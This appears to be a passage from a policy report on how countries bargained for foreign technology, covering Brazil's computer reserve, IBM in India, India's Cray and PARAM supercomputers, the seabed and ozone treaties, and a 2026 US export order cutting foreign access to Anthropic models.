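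On 6 October 1986, President Reagan found Brazil's policy unreasonable and a burden on American trade, according to his *Memorandum on Determination Under Section 301 of the Trade Act* (Reagan, 1986). On 30 December he suspended the parts of the case about the reserve and administrative procedures, citing favourable developments. On 30 June 1987 he kept those parts suspended but told the Trade Representative to go on investigating barriers to American investment (Reagan Library, 1987).

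On 13 November, in another statement from the Reagan Library (1987), Reagan announced that he intended to raise tariffs on Brazilian exports and ban some Brazilian computer products. Brazil kept its import limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Will Keep Computer Import Limits--Brazil* reported that influential Brazilian protectionists insisted the country must not give in. The United States did impose tariffs on Brazil in October 1988, but over medicines.

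The reserve lapsed in 1992, on schedule. American pressure had helped to win minor changes, and Brazilian officials told the Americans they were considering legal protection for software. But the law's Brazilian supporters were losing faith in it by then. In early 1987 Colonel Edison Dytz, one of the law's architects and a former head of the secretariat, began to criticise both the policy and his own earlier defence of it. He had since set up a computer consulting firm, which gave him a commercial interest, but he also knew the policy first-hand.

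Seward's *The Trajectory of Brazilian State Autonomy IV* reports Dytz's criticism and also describes how the reserve worked against firms that did their own research. The law kept foreign companies out of the market, but not smuggled components or copies of foreign designs, so a firm that paid engineers to develop a computer had to compete with firms that had avoided the cost. Critics also complained that the government was slow to keep its promise to raise spending on technological research to 2 per cent of national income.

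The smuggling is also evidence that components cost more in Brazil than abroad, though it doesn't show how much more. The policy clearly raised costs for customers, including factories and banks that needed computers for their own work. The US government complained, among other things, that the law severely limited purchases of foreign equipment and technology for modernising industry, and Brazilian manufacturers had reason to agree.

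Local firms also failed to catch up with the leading designs. In the mid-1980s they moved into superminis, the next size up, by buying foreign technology. Firms that copied stayed behind too, because they could not start until another company's machine was on sale.

Beck's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, gives a more favourable account. Beck found that Brazilian officials drew local banks and industrial groups into the computer business, helped build domestic technical ability, and limited the influence of foreign computer companies for more than a decade, although the industry's characteristics favoured foreign capital.

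Seward and Beck can both be right. Brazil gained engineers, firms and time, but it did not make research more profitable than copying. As a result, many of the firms were unlikely to survive open competition. Beck found that Mexico also won gains from computer companies with more limited ambitions, which suggests that some of Brazil's gains did not need a closed market.

### IBM's departure from India

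India's Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1973 required foreign companies to cut their stakes in Indian businesses to 40 per cent or get the central bank's permission to keep more. The Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, reports that 881 companies asked for permission and 150 got it. By 1977-78 only 54 had applied to leave the country, so most foreign companies evidently preferred reducing their stakes to leaving.

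IBM was one of the companies that left. It had sold and rented machines in India since the 1950s through a branch it owned outright. By the 1970s its main computer there was the 1401, a model from 1959, which a veteran of the Indian industry calls "totally obsolete" in Frontline's *The road to IT greatness*. Members of parliament had investigated both IBM and its British rival ICL. Business Today suggests that the department of electronics already wanted IBM under its control and that the 1973 law gave it a convenient way to pursue this.

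India required IBM to turn its branch into an Indian company and reduce the foreign share to 40 per cent, according to a minister's answer in the Lok Sabha (1977). IBM refused because it wanted to protect its intellectual property, according to the Observer Research Foundation. In December 1977 the prime minister, Morarji Desai, told the upper house that IBM would close its Indian operations by the end of May 1978 (Rajya Sabha, 1977). ICL accepted the 40 per cent rule and stayed.

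India had planned for the maintenance of IBM's machines after the company left. Desai also announced that IBM would hand over its spare parts, tools and test equipment to the state-owned Computer Maintenance Corporation, so customers could keep using their machines. The corporation took over the maintenance of 800 IBM installations, according to *1976-1985*, a history in the Indian trade magazine Dataquest.

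This was possible because IBM's computers were on its customers' premises and Indian engineers knew how to repair them. IBM had trained many of those engineers. Business Today credits the company with creating a pool of skilled programmers and maintenance staff before it left.

New Indian firms took some of the market. In 1976, Shiv Nadar and six friends had used 175,000 rupees to found the firm that became Hindustan Computers Limited. But India still wanted foreign technology, and IBM, which still wanted the Indian market, began exploring business there again in 1980. Its first customer was the Computer Maintenance Corporation. *The Changing Multinational Corporation—A Nation State's Relationship* (Negandhi and Palia, 1987) describes relations easing in the 1980s after India and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding.

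### The Cray and the PARAM 8000

Supercomputers were harder to buy, because India needed the American government's approval as well as a willing seller. Indian meteorologists wanted one to forecast the monsoon, but the same machine could have helped to design nuclear weapons, and some American officials feared that the Soviet Union might obtain the technology. In 1985 President Reagan promised to sell India advanced technology, but the two governments then spent a year in deadlock over safeguards.

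In December 1986 India and the United States reached a tentative agreement on the sale of one Cray supercomputer for $15 million, although India wanted at least two. It would have been the first such sale to a non-Western country, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

The United States also chose the model. In November 1987 Natwar Singh, a foreign affairs minister, told the Rajya Sabha (1987) that Washington would release the Cray XMP-14 but not the more powerful XMP-24. When a member asked why India was settling for an inferior machine, Singh replied that the two had identical processors, that the XMP-14 met India's needs, and that the two governments would consult regularly so that future sales kept up with the technology. The NCMRWF, India's centre for medium-range weather forecasting, dedicated its single-processor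 machine on 25 March 1989. A page on the computer's history is titled *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021).

Martin and Raghuram recount in *Fray over Cray* that the Cray stayed under direct American security after delivery, until 1994, and that Indian aeronautical engineers could not use it. Indian newspapers complained of "American highhandedness", and Cray's officials cited those complaints as evidence that the safeguards worked. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Washington no longer considered a promise of peaceful use enough. With the Cray, it could watch how the customer used the machine.

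In 1987 India started a programme to build its own supercomputer. A paper published by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, gives the delays over the Cray as the main motive. The government created a new centre, C-DAC, and gave it three years and 300 million rupees, about one and a half times the roughly 200 million rupees that India had paid for the Cray. C-DAC's own slides in *Supercomputing in India* give its goal as a peak speed of one gigaflop, or a billion arithmetic operations a second.

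C-DAC linked many ordinary processors, each with its own memory, instead of copying the Cray, which got its speed from one very fast processor. A programmer divided a problem such as a weather map among the processors, which exchanged results by passing messages. The processors were transputers, chips that the British firm Inmos had designed to be linked this way. The machine, the PARAM 8000, appeared in 1991 and ran as an add-on to imported workstations or personal computers.

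India had therefore replaced a finished machine that Washington controlled with parts it could buy more freely. A supplier could still have cut off the processors, but India had more alternatives for ordinary chips than for a Cray. C-DAC did the difficult part itself, connecting the processors and writing the software that made them work together.

Like C-DAC, the National Aerospace Laboratory in Bangalore was trying this. In 1994 the government asked it to build a standby for the Cray. In Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994), U. N. Sinha, the head of the laboratory's parallel processing unit, said his machine would cost 5 million rupees and match the Cray's computing power. His team still had to convince the forecasters. The comparison is too favorable to the Indian machine, because computing had become far cheaper since India bought the Cray, and the hardware price excludes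 the work of rewriting weather programs for a different design.

By 1996 the United States had relaxed its controls and Cray was back in the Indian market with newer machines. The PARAM may have helped India's bargaining position, since, as supporters of the Indian programme could argue, an embargo makes less sense once the customer can build a substitute. But there is no good way to separate its effect from other changes. The Cold War had ended, Washington was loosening its computer export rules for many countries, and clusters of cheap processors had become common elsewhere.

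The more certain gain was a group of engineers who could build the next machine, and C-DAC's PARAM series continued for decades. But for a few years, the scientists who had wanted the Cray, including the aeronautical engineers who were never allowed to use it, had weaker computers and got them later.

### South Korea

South Korea licensed a great deal of foreign technology while investing in its own engineering and research. Its government also screened licences and limited royalties in the early years, but relaxed the rules from the late 1970s. Large firms bought technology in pieces from several suppliers and put their own engineers to work on it. Hyundai built its first own-brand model, the Pony, with Italian styling and Japanese engines, and Samsung licensed the design of its first advanced memory chip from the American firm Micron in 1983. National spending on research rose from under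 half a per cent of income in the early 1970s to nearly 2 per cent by 1990, about the level that Brazil's government had promised but not reached. The Korean government also tied cheap credit to exports, so a firm that fell behind abroad could lose its support at home, whereas Brazil's computer makers sold mainly to customers who had little choice. Korea had advantages that others lacked, including a military alliance with the United States and early access to its market. In 1986 it agreed to the patent rules that the United States wanted, after its firms had spent two decades learning under looser ones.

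## Technology clauses in the seabed and ozone treaties

Brazil and India bargained for technology by controlling access to their own markets. Developing countries also tried to get it through two treaties that rich countries wanted for other reasons. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention required mining companies to sell their technology to a UN enterprise, but a 1994 agreement cancelled that duty before any company had to comply. In 1990 governments added a fund and a promise to transfer technology to the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and the fund still operates.

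### The duty to sell mining technology

Nodules rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on parts of the deep ocean floor, beyond any country's waters. In the 1970s developing countries wanted a UN body to mine them for everyone's benefit, while industrial countries wanted access for their own companies. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allowed both. A new International Seabed Authority would give companies contracts, and its own mining company, the Enterprise, would mine alongside them. Each applicant had to propose a site big enough for two mines, and the Authority would keep half of it for the Enterprise or a developing country.

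Only a few groups of companies were developing the equipment the Enterprise would have needed to lift nodules from about five kilometres down. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, offered help with the Enterprise's finances and technology in return for secure access for private companies. Article 5 of the Convention's annex III turned the offer of technology into a detailed duty, which every applicant had to accept "without exception", according to the text of the annex on the Philippine website IMOA.

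If the Authority asked, a company had to license its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair and reasonable commercial terms, and supply the manuals, training and advice needed to use it. The Authority could ask only if the Enterprise had failed to find equally good technology on the open market. Either side could take a dispute over the terms to commercial arbitration. A developing country that wanted to mine a reserved site had similar rights. The duty was to end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

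The rules also covered technology that mining companies did not own. For example, a company could not have used a special pump belonging to a Norwegian engineering firm without the firm's written promise to license the pump to the Enterprise as well. The firm might have had larger customers in offshore oil and little reason to make such a promise for one sale.

### The American refusal and the 1994 agreement

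In January 1982 President Reagan said that the United States could accept the treaty only if governments changed the mining rules. Among other conditions, he wanted the treaty not to force private companies to transfer technology, to give the United States more influence over the Authority's decisions, and to prevent amendments from binding the United States without the Senate's consent. The conference adopted the Convention that April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, Britain and West Germany abstained and later refused to sign, and France and Japan voted in favour. Since Reagan had several objections, dropping the technology clause alone would probably not have won him over.

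The United States lost little by staying out of the Convention. It wanted the rules on navigation, especially the right of its ships to pass through straits, but it argued that these were already customary law, which it could rely on without joining. A 1980 American law let companies apply to their own government for seabed licences. Several other industrial countries passed similar laws and agreed to avoid overlapping claims.

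Banks would probably have wanted a company's right to its site to be generally recognised before lending money for a mine, and developing countries could withhold that recognition. This mattered less because companies were not ready to start mining. Metal prices were low for much of the 1980s, and the companies cut back their work. Developing countries also wanted different things from the seabed. Zambia and Zaire, which mined copper and cobalt on land, wanted limits on seabed production. India had its own exploration programme and in 1987 became the first country to register a site under the Convention's interim rules, so it needed the clause less than most developing countries did.

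The Convention was due to take effect in November 1994, and nearly all of its ratifiers were developing countries. They would have had to fund the Authority without contributions from the largest economies, and few of them had any prospect of mining. After four years of informal talks, the General Assembly adopted an agreement in July 1994 that rewrote the mining rules.

Under the new text on technology, in ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Section 5. Transfer of Technology*, the Enterprise and developing countries are to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they cannot get it, the Authority "may request" that companies and their governments cooperate. Article 5 of annex III "shall not apply", so a company no longer had to grant a licence, though governments still promised to make sure that their companies cooperated. The agreement also cancelled the governments'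 duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine.

After developing countries gave up the clause, most industrial countries joined the Convention. The United States, the clause's main opponent, signed the 1994 agreement but never joined the Convention because the Senate did not approve it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under the 1980 law.

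### Why the ozone treaty needed China and India

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and electronics. Wherever people release them, they rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In September 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out.

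China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. This did little immediate damage, because the treaty's members accounted for more than 90 per cent of the world's production and use of the chemicals it controlled. The worry was that production and use would grow in the countries outside it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, told governments in London that two of the countries still outside had over a third of the world's people.

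India used about 10,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1991. The ozone treaty's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person would have allowed its roughly 850 million people about 255,000 tonnes, and outside the treaty that limit would not have applied. *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Jha and Hoffmann), a collection of case studies for UNCTAD, reports that Indian firms bought CFC technology for $1.5 million in the late 1980s and were setting up plants that would export about 70 per cent of their output.

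Both governments wanted money to cover the cost of switching to other chemicals, and technology on fair terms, before they would join. India also complained that the original treaty discriminated against developing countries.

### The London bargain

In June 1990 the treaty's members met in London, with China and India attending as observers. They agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000 and to create a Multilateral Fund, which would pay the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries. If a refrigerator factory spent $1 million converting its production line and then saved $200,000 on materials, the Fund could pay the remaining $800,000. It could not pay for a new line that the factory would have bought anyway.

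Contributions to the 1979 science and technology fund had been voluntary, but rich countries had to contribute to the new Fund in proportion to their shares of the UN budget, with a ceiling of 25 per cent for the United States. The money had to be additional to their other aid. Seven developing and seven rich countries sat on the Fund's executive committee. If they could not reach a consensus, a decision needed two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so rich countries could not outvote the recipients.

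Governments promised to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best substitutes reached developing countries quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions". This promise was hardly firmer than what Group B had accepted in the UN technology code, since private companies still owned the patents. At the same meeting, a delegate from a developing country complained that rich countries passed laws to stop the transfer of harmful technology but said they could not guarantee the transfer of safe technology.

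The amendments also gave developing countries a stronger protection. They state that these countries' ability to comply will depend on the money and technology they receive. A country that could not meet its targets because it had received too little could notify the treaty's secretariat. The other members would then have to consider its case, and could not start proceedings against it in the meantime.

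The Fund's first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993. Members could raise it by up to $80 million as more countries joined, and Jha and Hoffmann report that the increase was meant for China and India. Margaret Thatcher told the meeting that Britain would give at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers joined. The United States was to provide a quarter of the total, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The newspaper called the Fund the first of its kind for a global environmental problem.

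One large contributor, which the official report does not name, insisted that the arrangement should set no precedent for other negotiations. At the close, the Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in September 1992.

### The Fund's record

The budgets that the Multilateral Fund lists for 1991 to 2026 add up to about $6.2 billion. Most three-year budgets after the first ranged from $450 million to $573 million, and the budget for 2024 to 2026 rose to $965 million.

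Payments began slowly. India estimated that the whole change would cost $1.96 billion, but the executive committee never accepted that figure. By July 1998 the committee had approved about $49 million for Indian projects, and by the end of 1997 the country had received about $15 million. Indian firms complained of long forms, delays and arbitrary cuts.

The Fund spent larger sums once it began paying to close CFC plants. Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015), in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*, report that the committee approved $150 million for China in 1999 and $82 million for India the next year. Five countries received a total of $275 million to stop making CFCs by 2010. By 2015 the treaty's members had phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Seidel and Ye (2015), in *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund*, attribute this success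 to political will and new technology.

Many of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments extended the treaty to them in Kigali. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that the Fund supports plans in 91 countries. But governments have become less willing to pay what their own advisers recommend. The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The members approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), little more than half of the panel's lowest figure.

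### Disputes over HFC-134a

The worst quarrels were over HFC-134a, which replaced the usual CFC in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Jayashree Watal, who had earlier negotiated for India on patents, described the Indian side in Jha and Hoffmann's collection. Indian CFC makers wanted to produce the new chemical themselves. A foreign company quoted one of them $25 million for the process. Alternatively, the Indian company could enter a joint venture with the foreign company as majority owner, or accept limits on its exports. Indian producers thought the technology was worth at most $8 million, and only about $2 million once the price of HFC-134a had fallen to $3 a kilogram.

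Watal relied mainly on interviews with the Indian buyers, who had a reason to call the price too high. The seller also had a reason to charge more than its research had cost, because the buyers wanted to compete with it abroad. The buyers' own valuation assumed ordinary profits from the process and left out the sales that the seller would lose to them.

The Fund gave the Indian producers little help. Down To Earth's *A case of myopia?* criticized it for not covering the high cost of patents. The Fund's rules listed patents and royalties among the costs it could pay, but its executive committee admitted that it might not always cover what companies charged. The committee also expected to pay only one technology fee per country. Donors would pay for a country to develop its own process only if the country gave up any later claim to money for buying one. India refused, and in 1993-94 two of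 its firms hired a government laboratory in Hyderabad to work on HFC-134a, with the firms and the government paying for the work.

When South Korea joined in 1992, it used 0.62 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person, too much to count as a developing country under the treaty. It cut this to 0.29 kilograms the next year and gained the longer deadline, but agreed not to ask the Fund for money. Royalties for substitutes were so high that Korean firms took them as a refusal to sell.

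High royalties and export bans were not typical of Korean licences at the time. Of 168 technologies that Korean firms licensed from Japan in 1994, only seven came with an export ban, whereas most Andean licences of the 1960s had one. The terms for HFC-134a were therefore probably meant to protect a new and valuable market.

Korea's government funded a research programme that produced commercial plants for two temporary substitutes and a design for an HFC-134a plant. By then foreign suppliers had made that plant hard to justify. The price of imported HFC-134a in Korea fell from $15,000 a tonne in 1992 to about $4,400 in early 1996.

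Factories that only used the chemicals could switch much more easily. In India, makers of spray cans could change to a propellant that cost a third to a half as much as CFCs, and no patents blocked the switch. The Fund had also approved 251 projects to convert factories in developing countries to HFC-134a, well before those countries could make the chemical themselves.

Developing countries eventually learned to make HFC-134a. China put $17 million of the money it received for closing CFC plants into an HFC-134a plant that used a Chinese company's own patents. By 2015 developing countries made about half of the world's supply, and one Indian company was among the producers. Seidel and colleagues note that this growth began around 2005, after the first patents had expired. They could not tell whether patents had delayed it or whether demand had been too low before then. Writing to inform governments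 that were considering limits on HFCs, they conclude that patents had done little to slow the move away from CFCs. That seems right for the treaty's purpose, but it does not address the complaint of the Indian producers, who lost a decade in a market they had hoped to enter.

### Leverage from shared harm

China and India could hurt rich countries by staying out of the ozone treaty, because their CFCs would have damaged the shared ozone layer. Developing countries had no such leverage over seabed mining. Ministers could also work out the price of the ozone bargain in advance, which for the United States was $40 million over three years, or $60 million if China and India joined. Under the seabed clause, companies would have had an open-ended duty to equip a competitor.

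This also explains the limits of the ozone bargain. Rich countries needed Indian factories to stop making and using CFCs, so they paid for that. They did not need an Indian firm to make HFC-134a, since their own companies could sell it to India.

Low costs help explain why countries complied with the ozone deal and why donors kept paying, but they do not explain why the first budget set aside a sum for China and India to join. There were few chemicals to replace, and the replacements were cheap. Seidel and colleagues cite an estimate that from 1986 to 1997 related chemicals replaced only about 20 per cent of CFC use. The rest of the reduction came from recycling, fewer leaks and other methods, few of which needed a patent licence. But governments did not know in 1990 that replacing CFCs would be this easy. Early forecasts put the price of HFC-134a at three to eight times that of CFCs, and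 it settled at about double.

Shared harm may not be enough to persuade rich countries to pay when the cost is large and hard to estimate. Carbon dioxide emissions from poor countries also harm rich ones, yet climate negotiations have never produced a fund that promises to meet all the agreed costs of cutting those emissions. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the protocol's success to the Multilateral Fund and its guidelines on technology, but warns against treating the protocol as a model.

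Industry's support for the ozone treaty is a more serious difficulty. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, helped shape the treaty in its own interest. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international limits would create a market for substitutes that only a few companies could make. The seabed companies had no such reason to welcome their treaty. The two cases therefore differ both in what companies wanted and in who would have suffered from a refusal, and comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. DuPont's interest helps explain the reluctance to license HFC-134a, because a company that hoped to sell the chemical would not want new producers. It explains the $80 million less well, although new treaty members also meant new customers.

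Trade bans may also have pushed developing countries to join, regardless of what the Fund offered. Thailand imported all its CFCs and exported electronics made with them. It joined in 1989, before the Fund existed, and fear of trade sanctions was its strongest reason, according to the case study in Jha and Hoffmann's collection. Korea made many of its own CFCs but depended on exports, and it joined without any funding. India made most of the CFCs it used and sold most of its products at home. The bans threatened mainly its new CFC plants and a few other industries, so it could wait for an offer.

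According to the Indian case study, governments rarely admit to joining a treaty under economic pressure, so these accounts may understate the effect of the bans. Even so, the countries joined in an order that fits how exposed each one was. The ability to cause harm helped only a country that could also withstand being shut out, and the same would apply to middle powers hoping to use AI safety as leverage.

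## The American order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Foreign users lost access to Anthropic's newest models in a single evening, on 12 June 2026, whereas India had spent years in negotiation before it lost American fuel for Tarapur. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to keep foreigners from using two models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it could not tell which of its users were foreign. The models came back within three weeks, but by then the American government had begun to take part in choosing who could use the strongest models.

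### From release to return

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, explains that he told agencies to design a voluntary scheme. A developer could give the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials would choose together. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

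Anthropic was meanwhile giving more foreigners access to Mythos, its most capable model. Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Less than two weeks before the cut-off, Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026). *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada's government got access early in June.

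On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model, as it recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards and feared that people could use the model to attack computer systems.

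Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Asking people at login would not have been enough, because other companies had built the models into their own products. For example, a Canadian programmer in Toronto could have worked for an American insurer and used a coding tool that sent requests to Fable 5. The insurer might not have known which model the tool used, but the programmer would still have been a foreign national with access to it. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a complete shutdown as the easiest way to comply. Anthropic's older models stayed available to everyone.

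On 26 June Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, which let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions. Fable 5 remained under the order. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

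OpenAI accepted limits on its newest model, GPT-5.6, in the same week. It had shown the model to the government, which asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of trusted partners whose names the company had shared with officials (Combs 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). OpenAI called this a short-term step and said that such reviews were not sustainable. Commerce had ordered Anthropic to restrict its models, while the government had only asked OpenAI, but most foreign customers were shut out in both cases.

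Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his announcement on X, in which he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. The approved American organisations already had Mythos 5 back, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including foreign ones. The administration later lifted the limits on OpenAI too.

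### How a letter made a service into an export

Most American export controls are public, so a company can check the Commerce Department's lists to see whether its product needs a licence for its customer's country. But Commerce may also tell one company privately that a particular export needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner.

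Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows a licence requirement where goods or technology might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about those agencies, but says nobody had used the regulation to justify a worldwide licence requirement before.

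Most unusually, the letter treated access to a service as an export. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, only the question and the answer cross the border. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, provided the company did not hand over technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

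Lutnick instead treated access to the models as a release of controlled technology. American law already counted the release of such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Together, these rules meant that Anthropic could have committed an offence by answering a question from a German student in Boston.

Mayer Brown found two weaknesses in this reasoning. Commerce's regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name the item. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power. The bill is weak evidence at best, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

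Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order as beyond the government's authority. The government withdrew the order soon afterwards, which probably left the court little to decide. A congressional letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), questioned the new use of export-control powers. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to.

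### The 2025 rule on AI exports

The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have given allies a clearer idea of where they stood. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced AI chips with few limits. Most other countries could import them up to a cap. China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo could not buy them.

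The rule also controlled the weights of the most capable closed models. Poland, for example, was in the middle tier, so a Polish company would have faced limits on the chips it could buy, and an American developer would have needed a licence to put its best model's weights on a computer in Warsaw. But the rule did not cover use over the internet, so Poles could have kept using the same model that way.

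In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, because the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, Lutnick restricted two American models more tightly than the rule would have, and he made no distinction between Britain and China. The rule would therefore have been better for the eighteen allies than what replaced it, but only while an administration kept it. Countries in the middle tier have less reason to miss the rule, since they escaped its ceilings on chips.

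### The government's case and Anthropic's

The administration made its case mostly through officials talking to reporters. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official accusing Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response to the weakness Amazon's researchers had found. The administration said Anthropic had not taken the weakness seriously. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter raised the danger of Chinese and Russian military intelligence using the models.

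There are arguments for the order that the officials did not make. Barring only Chinese and Russian users would have achieved little if the company could not tell who its users were. The Commerce Department also had few other tools. Just Security, which criticized the order, wrote that without broader AI safety rules the department might have to send private, one-off letters.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that if such evidence were enough to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people, applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

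Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do everything Fable 5 had done in Amazon's tests. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but outsiders could check it. If the finding is right, then as far as this weakness is concerned, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence withheld nothing it could not get from other models.

The larger dispute remains unsettled. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with safeguards, and Anthropic itself thought somebody would probably find a way past nearly all of them eventually. The company believed its monitoring would catch such people in time, but the government was not willing to rely on that. Anthropic returned to the market after adding a safeguard that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The company also promised officials earlier access to its strongest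 models, staff to work with them, and computing power for their tests.

Some people suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes this less likely, though it does not explain why only Anthropic got an order.

### Reactions in allied countries

The Canadian government had gained access to Mythos only days before the order, and Canadian commentators took the order as proof that middle powers needed guaranteed access to foreign models. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called it a "massive wake-up call". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so he had a commercial interest in that view.

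European governments mainly asked for more access. The NATO allies met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, and *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes their frustration at Washington's swings between export controls and wider access. EU institutions had openly demanded access to Mythos. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that the allies needed to adopt such tools before their adversaries did. But the summit's official agenda barely covered the subject, and the alliance does not seem to have made a joint demand.

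The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to trace every product that might call a restricted model, find out which foreign staff could use it, and prepare to reroute requests to another model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommended in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic computers, keep open-weight models as a fallback and share capacity with neighbours. They did not think most states could afford to train their own frontier models.

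India had guaranteed access to fuel for Tarapur under a signed agreement between governments, and Congress overrode it. The foreign users of 2026 had less protection. Businesses and governments in allied countries had no remedy in their contracts, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, and belonging to an alliance gave them no exemption. India could also run its reactors for a while on fuel it already held, whereas nobody can stockpile answers from a model on someone else's computer. India also held spent fuel and had made a promise of inspections that Washington wanted to protect, so American officials had to find it another supplier. The foreign users got Fable 5 back much sooner, but probably because the shutdown also hurt Anthropic and its American customers. If Anthropic had been able to separate foreign users from American ones, the pressure to restore foreign access would have been weaker.

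### Access to American models by late 2026

The order was no longer in force by July, but officials still had a say in who could use the models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners that received their restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Quartz (2026) describes a new programme, Gold Eagle, as the central body that would make these decisions.

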